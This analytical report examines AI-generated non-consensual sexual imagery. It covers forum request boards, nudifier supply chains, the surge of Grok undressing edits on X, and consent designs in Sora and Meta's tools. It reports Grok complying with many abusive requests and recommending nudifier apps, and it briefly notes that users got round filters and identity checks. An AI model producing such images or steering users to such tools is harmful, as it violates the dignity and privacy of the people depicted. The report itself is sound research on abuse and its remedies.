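People without the skill or hardware to make sexual images with AI can ask someone else to make them. Cui, Wu and Zhang studied a board for such requests on 4chan, an anonymous and lightly moderated forum, from 27 January to 8 March 2026. They identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos. An automated detector attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family of open-weight models, and 66.5% of the videos to another open-weight model, Wan. About a fifth of the material came from 61 users who posted under a name. Some of them refused requests for celebrities, and some asked for the target's name and her relationship to the requester.

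About 56% of the items showed non-celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Cui and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards people users know. The comparison is shaky because earlier studies looked at places such as the website Mr. Deepfakes, which allowed only celebrities as targets. Cui and colleagues also didn't check whether an unfamiliar face in a synthetic image belonged to a real person. The 16,876 requests are better evidence of what users want, and three quarters of them were for non-celebrities.

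### After Mr. Deepfakes closed

Mr. Deepfakes opened in 2018, a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum, and became one of the largest sites of its kind. It closed in May 2025 when a service provider cut it off. The US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier, on 28 April.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the two events as a single shock and measured what happened on three other forums. One was 4chan's board for adult requests. The researchers call the other two Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

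Activity on the forums was changing anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. Instead, the researchers estimated what each deepfake section would have done without the shock, using a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other pornographic sections on the same forum that had followed a similar path beforehand. They took the gap between this estimate and actual activity as the effect. To judge whether a gap was unusual, they repeated the calculation for the other sections, as if the shock had hit each of them instead, and ranked the results. The data ran from November 2024 to September 2025.

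| Forum section | What was counted | Average weekly gap after the shock | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Website A, AI and fakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, AI and fakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
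| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |

In five of the seven comparisons, the deepfake section rose above its estimate, and no other section departed as sharply from its own. The 4chan result is statistically the weakest of these, because ranking first out of ten could easily be luck. The researchers read 1,000 opening posts from that board and found that 86.1% were requests for sexual deepfakes, so the extra posts there were probably about deepfakes too.

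This is good evidence that the shock did not suppress deepfakes on these forums, but weaker evidence that abuse moved there from Mr. Deepfakes, because nobody tracked individual users across sites. Activity on Website A also began to pull ahead in mid-March, before either event, and 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April after an unrelated incident.

Mr. Deepfakes also had too few posts to account for most of the increase, even if it was much busier at the end. It received 48,734 posts in its seven years, or roughly 130 a week, while the three forums together gained more than 4,000 a week. Better AI tools are one possible cause of the rest, and they would not have raised activity in the other pornographic sections used as controls.

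The study also ended before May 2026, when the Act began requiring platforms to remove reported images. It therefore tests whether a new criminal law and the loss of a large site deterred people, but provides little evidence about what enforced removals would do.

After Civitai banned models of real people in spring 2025, users uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to another host, Hugging Face, according to a 404 Media report that Ding and colleagues cite. Deleted models also survive in archives. Cui and colleagues found that 4chan users shared nearly all their sexual models through one such archive, and that the original hosts had deleted 63% of those models at least once.

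The ban still made some models harder to get. Medeiros and colleagues quote a 4chan user who complained that people now had to make private replacements and that models of two celebrities could not be found.

### The audit of the European Parliament

In *Targeted and Ignored*, a 2026 paper for the German think tank Agora Digital, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked celebrity pictures or voyeuristic photos. They ran the searches between 26 and 30 September 2026, two months before the EU's ban on nudification apps began to apply. They linked 50 MEPs to such material, of whom 46 were women, or about one in six of all women MEPs.

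The members counted as "linked" fall into overlapping groups. Only eight, all women, had manipulated sexual images of themselves online at the time, which is about 3% of the women. For 37 members, Google still listed a page under their name although the content had gone or may never have existed. For 26, it listed pages on websites that the authorities had already seized. The one-in-six figure therefore measures the share of women MEPs whose names are associated with this trade, and quoting it as the share depicted in deepfakes overstates the result.

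The audit also found 22 of the 50 members on what the researchers call gateway sites, which put a link to an AI generation tool next to a politician's biography or portrait. These pages save users some of the same steps that X's edit button did, because they bring the tool and the target's photo together. They also depend on search engines for visitors.

Shultz and colleagues want search engines to automatically remove every result from a seized website. They also want app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars to be legally required to check whom they serve.

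### Which suppliers can a nudifier replace?

Pressure on a supplier works best if its customers can't easily find another. App stores come closest to this, since Apple and Google run the two main ones. Ding and colleagues report that the nudifying apps the Tech Transparency Project counted in the two stores in January 2026 had a total of 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue could still find such apps easily in March but not in June, by which time Apple and Google had removed 43 apps that Indicator had flagged.

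App stores also have power over much larger companies. In April 2026 NBC News reported that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its store over sexualised deepfakes. But a nudifier that runs as a website or a Telegram bot doesn't need a store listing of its own.

Hosting looks like another weak point. In Indicator's 2025 study of 85 nudifier sites, Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62, and 53 let users sign in with Google. If these companies acted together, they could disrupt most of the market at once. Losing a supplier can close a site for good, as it did with Mr. Deepfakes, but it doesn't always. Lakatos reports in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, the article based on that study, that some nudifiers had shut down under pressure but the industry as a whole had adapted.

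Payment companies have less control than they seem to. Many sites display the logos of familiar payment services but send customers through cryptocurrency intermediaries, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. Most of the Telegram bots accept the app's own currency, which users can buy through Apple's and Google's stores. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite earlier research in which sellers of other problematic content also found new ways to get paid. On 4chan, people do much of the work for free, so there is no payment to block.

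Money does matter for promotion, however. Medeiros and colleagues found 3,683 Reddit posts and comments that mentioned a commercial nudifier. Two thirds contained a referral link, which typically earns the poster free credits. In October 2025 the most mentioned service gave itself the right to cancel these rewards, and mentions of it fell sharply. Some of its users moved to other services, but the drop suggests that many promoters stop when they are no longer rewarded.

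Advertising may have attracted more attention than it deserves. Meta promised a crackdown on nudifier ads in June 2025, but it ran more than 25,000 of them that year, according to Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* (2026). Patane, in *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, a report for the research company Graphika, found that advertisers had replaced explicit wording with hints to avoid moderation. Patane also found about 45,000 apparently automated X accounts promoting a single nudifier, but the most active accounts got almost no response.

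Display ads accounted for only 2.7% of visits to the ten most popular nudifier sites studied by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, and social media for 3.6%. People who went straight to a site accounted for 52.4%, and unpaid search results for 25%. Some direct visitors may have first heard of the site through an ad, but these figures still suggest that search engines could do more than advertising platforms to reduce traffic.

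Search engines make this material easy to find. Ding and colleagues cite research by Genevieve Oh, who ran 6,000 Google searches for deepfakes of 100 public figures. The first page of results included a deepfake pornography site in 99.69% of those searches. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro doubt that hiding such sites would deter many people, because illegal markets on the dark web have grown despite being hard to find. That comparison may be too pessimistic, since people who use dark-web markets have already shown they will tolerate a lot of inconvenience.

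None of these measures affects a model that someone has already downloaded, so Cui and colleagues want hosting sites to focus on screening models before publishing them instead of deleting them later.

### What convenience changes

Displacement is a problem for supply-chain measures too, because nudifiers can switch hosts when Cloudflare drops them, just as users can switch tools when Grok refuses. Either measure works only if switching is troublesome enough that some people give up. Critics of the supply-chain view think that casual abusers do give up, and that closing the most convenient tool therefore prevents their abuse instead of displacing it.

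Their main evidence is a comparison by Conger and colleagues. At its peak in 2023, Mr. Deepfakes hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people. Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, roughly 40 times as many items as the forum had gathered in about five years. Open-weight models and nudifiers were available throughout, so their existence alone hadn't produced public abuse on that scale.

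The comparison is imperfect because a pornographic video takes more work to make than a bikini picture, Mr. Deepfakes accepted only celebrities, and some of Grok's images will have shown people who consented or did not exist. Still, a gap this large is hard to explain unless convenience was a factor.

The number of people involved supports the same conclusion. Only 1,880 people ever contributed material to Mr. Deepfakes, according to figures cited by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro. Fontana and colleagues found 839 people who had Grok make NSII in five weeks of early 2026, even though they saw only a sample of its output and X had already restricted the tool. Most of the 839 had a single confirmed case, as one would expect if many were acting on impulse.

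The alternatives also require more patience. On the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied, only 22.6% of requests led to an image that their software could match to the target. Medeiros and colleagues counted direct replies on a different 4chan board and found that 62 of 17,702 requests for images succeeded. Grok immediately complied with 82% of requests in the first Reuters test.

Even committed users liked having a mainstream tool. In the 4chan posts that Medeiros and colleagues collected between June and November 2025, before X added its edit button, Grok accounted for 12.9% of all mentions of AI models, slightly more than Stable Diffusion at 11.7%. These counts don't measure how many images each model produced, and Cui and colleagues later found few cases on 4chan of people getting round the restrictions of general-purpose services. But if people with access to unrestricted models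 were still talking about Grok, its refusals probably mattered to them.

Public counts, however, miss the images people make privately on nudifiers. If one in twenty of the 40 million monthly visitors made a single image, that would be 2 million images a month, and researchers would never see most of them. Comparing Grok with a sharing forum shows how much convenience increased public abuse, but it can't show that Grok produced more abusive images than all nudifiers combined.

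### Nudifier traffic before and after the Grok restrictions

Traffic to nudifiers in early 2026 could help show which view is right. Visits should have risen after X restricted Grok in January if people mostly switch tools, but stayed about the same if Grok had mainly attracted people who would not have sought out another tool.

Nobody seems to have published the figures needed to check whether abuse moved elsewhere. Ten of the top nudifiers had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's research ran from December 2025 to March 2026, which spans the restrictions, but it published only one monthly total, 40 million visitors across 181 sites. The higher total does not show growth, because it counts visitors instead of visits and covers many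 more sites. A useful comparison would follow the same sites week by week from November to March.

Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because Grok may have both competed with nudifiers and sent people to them. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's data, 1.3 million visits to nudifying sites and apps came from X, more than from any other social network except YouTube. Patane saw X users reply to pictures of undressed women, some of them made by Grok, and ask the chatbot which app had made the picture or which was best. Grok named specific nudifiers and linked to their websites. If it had refused to answer, the nudifiers would have lost one source of free publicity.

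## How much of the abuse on X came from the feature and how much from the model

Grok's convenience attracted people who would probably never have looked for a nudifier, but they would have gotten no images if Grok had refused. Supporters of the design view therefore stress how many people asked, while supporters of the guardrail view stress how often Grok complied. Both can cite real figures from X, but the figures measure different things, and combining them takes some arithmetic.

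### A formula for public abuse

Four factors multiply to give the number of abusive images that appear in public:

public abusive images = image requests × share of requests that are abusive × compliance rate × share published

Suppose people make 1,000 image requests, of which 300 are abusive. If Grok carries out half of the abusive requests and publishes every result, 150 abusive images appear. Halving any one of the four factors would reduce that to 75.

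Product design mostly affects the number of requests and the share of images published. Refusals and filters affect the compliance rate, and the threat of a ban or prosecution may lower the share of requests that are abusive. Because these factors multiply, nobody can divide the 150 images into those caused by the feature and those caused by the model, just as nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. It still makes sense to ask which factor changed when the number of images on X rose or fell.

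The number of images Conger and colleagues counted rose 14.1-fold after Musk's posts of 31 December, from 311,762 in nine days to more than 4.4 million. If the number of abusive images grew at the same rate, a filter that stopped 90% of them would still leave about 40% more than before the surge. A filter would have to stop 93% to return the number to its earlier level. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini blocked 88.8% of harmful edits to everyday photos and GPT blocked 68.5%. Filters with those rates would leave 1.6 and 4.4 times as many abusive images as before the surge.

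A supporter of guardrails can reply that the growth in volume would not have mattered if Grok had refused every abusive request, as its rivals did in the Reuters tests.

The illustration probably understates the growth in abuse. Nobody measured what share of Grok's images were abusive before Christmas, but the fad for undressing people drew users in, so that share most likely rose along with the total number of images.

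### Gaps in the known figures

Conger and colleagues counted images that the Grok account had posted, not requests, so the fourteenfold rise also reflects how often Grok complied and published the result. If Grok had begun to carry out twice the share of requests, the count would have doubled even if the number of requests had stayed the same.

The only published compliance rate for requests in public threads comes from Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026). Its reporters counted 102 requests for bikini edits in ten minutes on 2 January, and Grok carried out at least 21 fully and seven partly, a rate of 21% to 27%. The true rate may have been higher, because most of the requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes and Reuters could not always determine what Grok had done.

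The reporters also seem to have seen only a small part of the activity. Their tally averages about 600 requests an hour. A few days later, the researcher Genevieve Oh found the Grok account posting about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over a full day, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Oh's figure is fairly close to the Times estimate, which averages about 8,300 an hour for women alone. Requests may have grown between the reporters' tally and Oh's, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

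In private chats later in January, Reuters reporters measured much higher compliance rates, 82% and then 67%. The Irish Examiner noted that by then the public account was no longer producing the same flood of images. The company's chatbot therefore behaved differently depending on where people used it. Because a compliance rate describes one interface with its own instructions and filters, the 82% can't simply be used in a formula about public threads.

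The 3% that Fontana and colleagues found doesn't give a compliance rate either, because they kept only conversations in which Grok had made an image. Any requests that Grok refused are among the roughly 1.99 million conversations they excluded, and could still be counted. That count would miss requests that Grok ignored, because the researchers started from a page that lists Grok's replies.

The share of images that are published is easier to estimate, at least for requests in a thread. Grok posts those images automatically, according to eNCA's *UK woman felt 'violated, assaulted' by deepfake Grok images*, so the share is close to 100%. Sources disagree about whether images made with the edit button are published. PiunikaWeb (2025) wrote that X posts them as replies, while Ars Technica's *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing* says that editing without publicly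 prompting Grok keeps the results out of the public feed.

If Ars Technica is right, the Times count leaves out most of what people made with the button. The 4.4 million images would then have come from people tagging the Grok account in threads, which they had been doing since at least the spring of 2025. The button could have contributed indirectly, by showing people what Grok could do.

### Button, publicity or a more compliant Grok

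Journalists who covered the same two weeks named different causes. Fatimah linked the wave of complaints to the new edit button. Conger and colleagues wrote that interest surged when Musk shared the picture of himself in a bikini. Fortune (2026) reported that the problem grew rapidly when Grok "apparently began granting" large numbers of requests to alter other people's images, which would mean the model or its filters had changed.

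The button is older than some accounts suggest. PiunikaWeb described it on 25 December, four days before the date The Independent gave for it, and complained that users could not opt out and were not notified when someone edited their picture. Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people's images with Grok* (2025) explains that the button was new only on the website. Since at least April, people using the mobile app had been able to edit a stranger's photo by pressing and holding it.

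The timing makes the button alone a weaker explanation. It was available on at least six of the nine days before Musk's posts, yet the Grok account averaged only about 35,000 images a day over those nine days, compared with about 490,000 over the next nine. *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, a reprint of a story by Conger, Freedman and Thompson, puts the peak at nearly 600,000.

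Musk's posts don't fully explain the rise either, because it had apparently begun before them. The Quint, an Indian news site, searched X for undressing requests. The earliest recent request it found that Grok had granted was from 17 December. Requests became more frequent on the 27th, and by the 30th there were hundreds.

The image counts weakly support the same conclusion. The Center for Countering Digital Hate put the total from 29 December to 8 January at 4.6 million, about 200,000 more than the Times counted from 31 December. If the two counts are compatible, Grok posted roughly 100,000 images a day on 29 and 30 December, up from about 16,000 a day the week before. Daily volume would then have grown about sixfold before Musk's posts and about fivefold after them. However, a 5% difference in how the two teams counted would be enough to explain the 200,000-image gap.

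Press coverage and protest followed and may have fed the surge. Reuters reported that Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, found on New Year's Day that users were asking Grok to undress her in a photo she had posted the night before. When she objected publicly, copycats asked for more explicit versions. On 2 January, Musk responded to bikini edits of famous people with laughing emojis. By 6 January, officials in several countries had condemned the images. Their condemnation may have deterred some users and made others aware of the tool.

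### How much a change in compliance could explain

If the number of requests stayed the same, Fortune's explanation could account for the whole rise only if Grok carried out no more than 7% of image requests before 31 December, because it can't have carried out more than 100% afterwards. If the later rate was closer to the 27% that Reuters found, the earlier one would have to be about 2%.

Rates that low are hard to believe. Undressing requests had often succeeded since the spring, and one worker guessed that about 90% of them did. The count also includes harmless pictures, which Grok had little reason to refuse. So most of the rise must have come from more people asking, or from the same people asking more often.

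However, people make more requests when they see that the bot complies. Yukari told Reuters that she hadn't worried at first because she assumed the bot would not comply. Many users probably assumed the same until they saw a result in their feed. A small increase in Grok's compliance in late December could therefore have set off a large increase in requests. Fortune could then be right about the trigger, even though the direct effect was small.

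The evidence from X suggests that the abuse grew so fast because of the feature and its publicity, and that the growth did so much damage because guardrails were missing. A sudden surge in abuse will nearly always come from a surge in requests, because requests can multiply almost without limit while compliance can't exceed 100%. But a good guardrail can bring compliance close to zero, so the rise in requests doesn't show that changing the product was the better remedy.

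### What the paywall changed

The paywall is the closest thing to a test of product design alone, because for a few days X limited who could request images without announcing any change to what Grok would generate. Image features on X had previously been free with daily limits, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). From 9 January, users who requested an image in a reply got a message from Grok that they needed a subscription, which cost $8.

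Conger and colleagues don't say how much the number of images fell after the paywall, but AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22% of them beforehand, which allows a rough estimate. If those users had carried on as before and nobody else had subscribed, the total would have fallen by 78%, or from 14.1 to 3.1 in the earlier illustration. The actual fall may have been smaller, since some people will have paid, or larger, since the fad was also passing.

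The later data suggest a lasting drop in image-making. Bouchaud found that at least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok in the last week of December were requests for images. In the sample that Fontana and colleagues collected in February and March, Grok made an image in only 2.5% of conversations. The comparison is loose because the first figure counts requests and the second counts completed images, so more refusals by Grok would also have lowered the second. Even so, image-making had clearly become a much smaller part of Grok's public use.

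Some of the abuse may have moved out of public view, because the paywall covered only replies to the Grok account. Ars Technica and TechSpot reported that free users could still edit images with the website's button or by pressing and holding a picture in the app. Someone who hit the paywall in a thread could therefore make the picture privately, and the Times count would include it only if Grok's account posted it.

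Part of the paywall's effect may have come from making users traceable, but CIR thinks that even paying in cryptocurrency would put off many casual abusers. Nobody has separated the effect of the price from the effect of being traceable.

### Why the fall below 10% is hard to credit

AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from 53% to under 10%. Refusals and filters may have caused the drop, but the paywall may also have contributed, since the drop came after the paywall and before X announced its block.

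Suppose first that a guardrail alone caused the drop. In late December, 53 of every 100 images showed people in minimal attire. To bring that share down to 10%, the guardrail would have had to block about 48 of the 53, because blocking images also shrinks the total. That is nine in ten, the same rate as in the illustration.

Suppose the paywall alone explains the change, and only 10% of verified users' images had been of this kind all along. For the overall share to reach 53%, the share among free users would have had to be about 65%. A gap that wide seems unlikely, though it's possible if free users joined mainly for the fad. AI Forensics could check this, since it evidently knows which December users were verified.

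An unannounced tightening of the guardrails is therefore probably the main explanation, although X's threat of suspensions on 3 January may also have deterred some users.

### Twitter's test of a warning before posting

A randomised experiment that the same platform ran in 2021, when it was still called Twitter, provides better evidence about friction. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) tested a warning that appeared when someone was about to send an offensive reply. The warning showed the reply and let the person edit it, delete it or send it anyway. It was meant to catch people in a "hot state", when they write things they may later regret.

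The experiment ran for six weeks and included 219,052 users who had each tried to send at least one English reply that Twitter's classifier flagged as offensive. Half were randomly assigned to receive the warning, up to twice a day, and the rest never received it. Before the experiment, annotators checked replies the classifier had flagged and agreed that 95% were toxic.

Users who could receive the warning sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, 6.4% fewer than the control group's 6.20. With groups this large, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The total number of replies did not change significantly, so the warning did not discourage people from taking part.

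Users who received a warning sent 69% of the replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. The overall reduction is smaller than one might expect from these figures, probably because many revised replies were still offensive and because users saw at most two warnings a day. Users also became more likely to send a reply unchanged each time they saw the warning.

People who went on to write many offensive replies reacted to their first warning much like people who wrote only one. This suggests that friction has some effect on persistent abusers, although a warning is unlikely to deter them for long. The finding is relevant to X because repeat requesters made more than half of the confirmed NSII there in the spring of 2026.

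Katsaros and colleagues also describe two smaller interventions that work before people post. In a 2019 study, Matias found that displaying the rules of a Reddit science forum made new members more likely to follow them. Seering and colleagues found that people wrote more positive posts after completing a CAPTCHA, a test to prove that a user is human, with images meant to put them in a good mood. Both studies suggest that small design changes affect behaviour, but neither measured image abuse.

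A warning is about the weakest friction a product can impose, since users can dismiss it with one click, so the 6.4% is a poor guide to what a paywall or a missing button would do. A warning also appears only if a classifier recognises the abuse, so it would miss many of the incremental edits that filters miss. A paywall avoids this problem because it applies to every request.

The table applies these effects to the surge, only as an illustration. The row for repeated wording assumes that X had blocked the stock phrases CIR found in more than half of abusive requests. CIR thinks blocking them would have been easy.

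| Hypothetical change during the surge | Abusive images left (level before 31 December = 1) |
|---|---|
| No change | 14.1 |
| A warning as effective as Twitter's | 13.2 |
| A filter that blocks the half of requests with repeated wording | 7.1 |
| Only users who were already verified can ask | 3.1 |
| A filter that stops nine in ten abusive images | 1.4 |
| The same filter, with only verified users | 0.3 |

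Only combining the filter with a limit on who can ask brings abuse below its old level, because the two reductions multiply. A company that doubts its filter can block nine in ten abusive requests might get a similar result from a weaker filter and a stricter limit.

Each row holds only if changing one factor leaves the others alone, which is doubtful. A filter might prevent more abuse than the table shows, because a fad can't spread if the first people to try it get nothing worth copying. It might also prevent less, because some users will reword a blocked request until it works. On 9 January, CIR's analysts needed only 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to make illegal images of children with Grok.

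### Which logs would settle it

X could answer much of the question from its own records. It would need a log of every image request from mid-December to late January, including those that Grok refused or ignored. Each entry would have to include whether the request came from a reply, the web button or the app, whether the user had a subscription, and whether X published the result. The company would also have to disclose when it changed the model, its instructions or its filters.

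Each explanation would produce a different pattern in that log. If Fortune is right, compliance jumped first and requests followed. If the button was the main cause, requests should have started to climb on 25 December, especially among people using the website. If Musk's posts were the main cause, requests should have climbed faster within hours of them. For the January fall, X could look at people who had subscribed before the paywall and check whether Grok began refusing requests it had granted them a week earlier.

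A staged rollout would have given stronger evidence than logs. X could have put the edit button on the photos of a random tenth of accounts, then compared the number of abusive edits per account with that for everyone else. Randomising by photo owner is better than randomising by user, because users given the button could target people both with and without it. X could also have applied a stricter filter to a random half of the accounts in each group, to test whether the reductions from withholding the button and tightening the filter multiply.

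An experiment that gives strangers a button they may use for abuse is hard to justify. Now that the feature exists, it would be more defensible to remove it for randomly chosen users and see what changes. X could also have introduced a later update to random groups. Engadget's *X has a slightly more functional photo editor now* describes that update, which lets users type edits for Grok to make. The 2021 experiment shows that the platform was once able to run such a test and willing to publish it.

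Outsiders can't do this work without the company's help. X refused to give Fontana and colleagues data, and Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* says the company also blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. The states now suing over Grok's images could ask a court for the logs. The European Commission may be able to examine them sooner, because on 8 January it extended an order requiring X to preserve its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026.

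## Whether a product can know that the person in a photo agreed

Even a complete log of image requests on X would not show whether the people in the photos had agreed to the edits, and neither the model nor its filters have that information. Supporters of the design view think a product can get around this by asking people in advance or by limiting whose pictures anyone can use. Supporters of the guardrail view doubt that companies will ever ask enough people, and would rather block sexualised edits of everyone.

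### What a photo doesn't show

A woman who posts a holiday photo has agreed to let people look at it, but not to let a stranger animate it. Letting a friend edit in a silly hat doesn't mean she has agreed to lingerie. Her consent depends on who is asking, what they want to do and who will see the result. She can also withdraw it the next day, and the photo looks the same whether or not she consents.

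Respecting the wishes of the person in a photo requires knowing who that person is, who is making the request, and what the first has allowed the second to do. A social network records which account made the request and which one posted the photo. The poster is often the person in the photo, but ex-partners, newspapers and schools post photos of other people too. Several of the settings described below record the poster's wishes, which are not quite the same as the consent of the person pictured.

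Five designs try to supply the missing permission or to make it unnecessary.

| Design | Who must act | Cost to honest users | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits of real people | The company | Nobody can edit a photo of a friend, or even of themselves | The system takes a real person for an invented one |
| Edits of one's own verified face only | The user, by passing an identity check | A face scan, and no edits of family or group photos | Someone passes the check as another person |
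| Likeness by invitation | The person depicted, by opting in | Friends who haven't signed up are unavailable | Permission stretches to uses the person never imagined |
| Opt-out setting | The person depicted or whoever posted the photo | Very little | People don't know about the setting, or it covers too little |
| No edits of photos in other people's posts | The company | Users have to save a photo and upload it | Abusers do the same |

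### Banning real people, or everyone except the user

A ban on editing real people removes the need to check for consent. OpenAI tried one in Sora, its app for making and sharing short AI videos, launched in September 2025. Users could turn a photo into a video only if the photo had no people in it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025).

The ban still requires software to judge content, because it has to recognise when a picture shows a person. That is easier than deciding whether an edit is sexual, but Fontana and colleagues sometimes disagreed with each other about whether a picture showed a real person.

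A ban on making videos from photos of people also rules out much that users want to do. On 23 March 2026, less than six months after launch, OpenAI relaxed its ban to let users make videos from photos of family and friends, according to *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). Users had to attest that everyone in the photo had consented. This returned the decision to the person making the request, who may be lying. OpenAI evidently didn't rely on the promise alone, because it applied stricter guardrails to these videos than to any others of real people.

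A company could instead ban edits only of famous people, whom it can recognise without asking anyone for a face scan. Sora tried to block public figures who had not opted in. On X, such a ban would have left out most targets, since celebrities and politicians made up about 29% of the people targeted in the conversations that Fontana and colleagues confirmed as NSII. That share is uncertain, as their model often assigned people to the wrong public role. A short list of banned faces would have protected even fewer people, because the two most frequently named people each appeared in only 28 of the 1,526 conversations.

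The opposite approach is to let people edit only pictures of themselves. The wording of users' requests gives a rough idea of what this rule might have done on X. In 1,469 of the 1,526 confirmed conversations, or about 96%, the user referred to the person in the picture as someone else, so a perfectly enforced rule might have blocked those conversations.

Fontana and colleagues stress that the wording doesn't prove consent, so some of the 1,469 blocked edits could have been consensual, and some of the 57 permitted ones could have been abuse. The split also doesn't show what would happen if X merely asked users whether they were the person in the photo, because such a rule would give them a reason to lie that they didn't have in early 2026.

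The rule would therefore need a face check, in which the user records a live video and software compares it with the photo. This is a fairly modest use of face recognition, because it compares one user with one picture and doesn't require the company to identify a stranger or keep a register of everyone's face. Even so, many people would refuse to give X a face scan in order to brighten a selfie.

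Nobody has measured how much harmless editing the rule would prevent. Among the conversations not confirmed as NSII, it would block those in which someone put a politician in a clown suit or repaired an old photo of a grandparent, but not those in which Grok drew a dragon or a logo. Counting the two groups would take another pass through the same data, and without that count the 96% shows only the rule's benefit.

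### Sora's likeness feature

Sora let people appear in one another's videos by invitation, through a feature first called "cameo" and later "characters". Users recorded audio and video of themselves while following instructions meant to prevent anyone from registering another person's face. They then chose one of four permission levels, which CCStartup (2025) lists as "only you", "people you approve", "friends" and "everyone".

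The user kept some control afterwards. Axios reported that Sora notified people when someone used their likeness. OpenAI said in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) that people could always see videos that included them, even another user's unpublished drafts, and could delete or report them. They could also revoke access to their likeness at any time. A woman targeted on X could only report the picture afterwards.

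Most of the recorded problems involved people who had chosen the "everyone" setting. On launch day the YouTuber Justine Ezarik posted that anyone could use her face and asked people not to abuse it. Other users quickly added her to their videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes her experience in an account of how some people got round the app's limits within hours. 9to5Mac noted that people who had granted permission had almost no say in what others did with their likeness, so a video could show a user expressing political views they opposed.

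Within a week, OpenAI added controls that let users restrict how other people's videos used their likeness, as well as who could use it. By March 2026, users could also turn on stricter guardrails that limited major changes to their appearance and kept their likeness out of embarrassing situations.

The experience of the journalist Katie Notopoulos shows why such restrictions are hard to write. She had let anyone use her face in Sora, and found that a stranger had made a video in which she appeared pregnant. The stranger's profile was all similar videos of women, which Notopoulos recognised as fetish content. The software developer Simon Willison quoted her account in *Sora might have a 'pervert' problem on its hands* (Willison, 2025) and doubted that any classifier could cover the enormous range of fetishes. Sora already banned nudity, but Branch, who wrote a critical letter about the app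 for the advocacy group Public Citizen, said in Fortune (2025) that women were still being harassed with fetish material that got past the restrictions.

In Notopoulos's case, the permission system worked as OpenAI had designed it. She had opted in, so the stranger was entitled to use her likeness. The mistake was assuming that a single decision about who may use a face could replace separate decisions about what they may do with it. A stricter permission level would have protected her, but it would also have kept out well-meaning strangers. It would not solve the problem between people who know each other, since harassers also target classmates and former partners, who may well have put them on the approved list.

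The identity check also had weaknesses. TIME reported that Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection company, defeated it within 24 hours for every well-known person it tried, though OpenAI replied that this had taken a sophisticated system. The journalist Taylor Lorenz said that her stalker was using Sora to make videos of her. Futurism's *It's Just a Jake* mentions her among people whose faces were appearing even though they hadn't opted in. An identity check is least likely to deter abusers such as stalkers. It should work better against the many people on X who had one confirmed case each, since most of them would presumably not have impersonated someone on camera to get a picture.

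These are individual stories, with no count of how many people used the feature without trouble, so they can't show how Sora's rate of abuse compared with Grok's. They suggest what kind of abuse remains when a product requires permission. The worst complaints were about the "everyone" setting and content that a nudity filter would not recognise. A permission system reduces the number of people who can make a request, but the model and filters still have to screen the requests that permitted users make.

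OpenAI didn't keep Sora open long enough to learn much more. It announced the closure on 24 March 2026, the day after it began allowing photos of family and friends. It said it was short of computing power and wanted to focus on fewer products, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), so the closure is poor evidence for or against the consent design. The app and website shut on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the end date for outside developers' access. In October OpenAI was negotiating to hand the model to a start-up that would turn it into a tool for film-makers, but the two companies had not agreed terms, according to 杨's *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by The Information.

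### Meta's three-day opt-out

On 7 July 2026, Meta launched an image generator, Muse Image, with a feature that let people put any adult with a public Instagram account in a picture by tagging the account. *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (Identity Theft Resource Center, 2026) explains that they needed only the person's username. The feature was on by default for public accounts, and Meta did not notify the people whose faces others used.

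Users could opt out, but Meta did not notify them about the feature, so they had to learn of it elsewhere. Kanchwala reports in *Instagram Users Raise Privacy Concerns Over Meta's AI Image Tool* that some users who opted out complained that the setting had switched itself back on. Critics included privacy advocates and celebrities' representatives. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) summed up the dispute as whether companies should get consent first or wait for people to object. On 10 July Meta withdrew the feature, saying that it had "missed the mark", Euronext reported.

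Three days was too short for anyone to measure abuse, so the episode is evidence about what the public will accept, not about harm. It does show that Meta could have built the other version, using the same tag to send the account's owner a request and holding the picture until the owner answered. Honest users would have had to wait, and Meta would have lost a good deal of use, since most people probably ignore requests from strangers.

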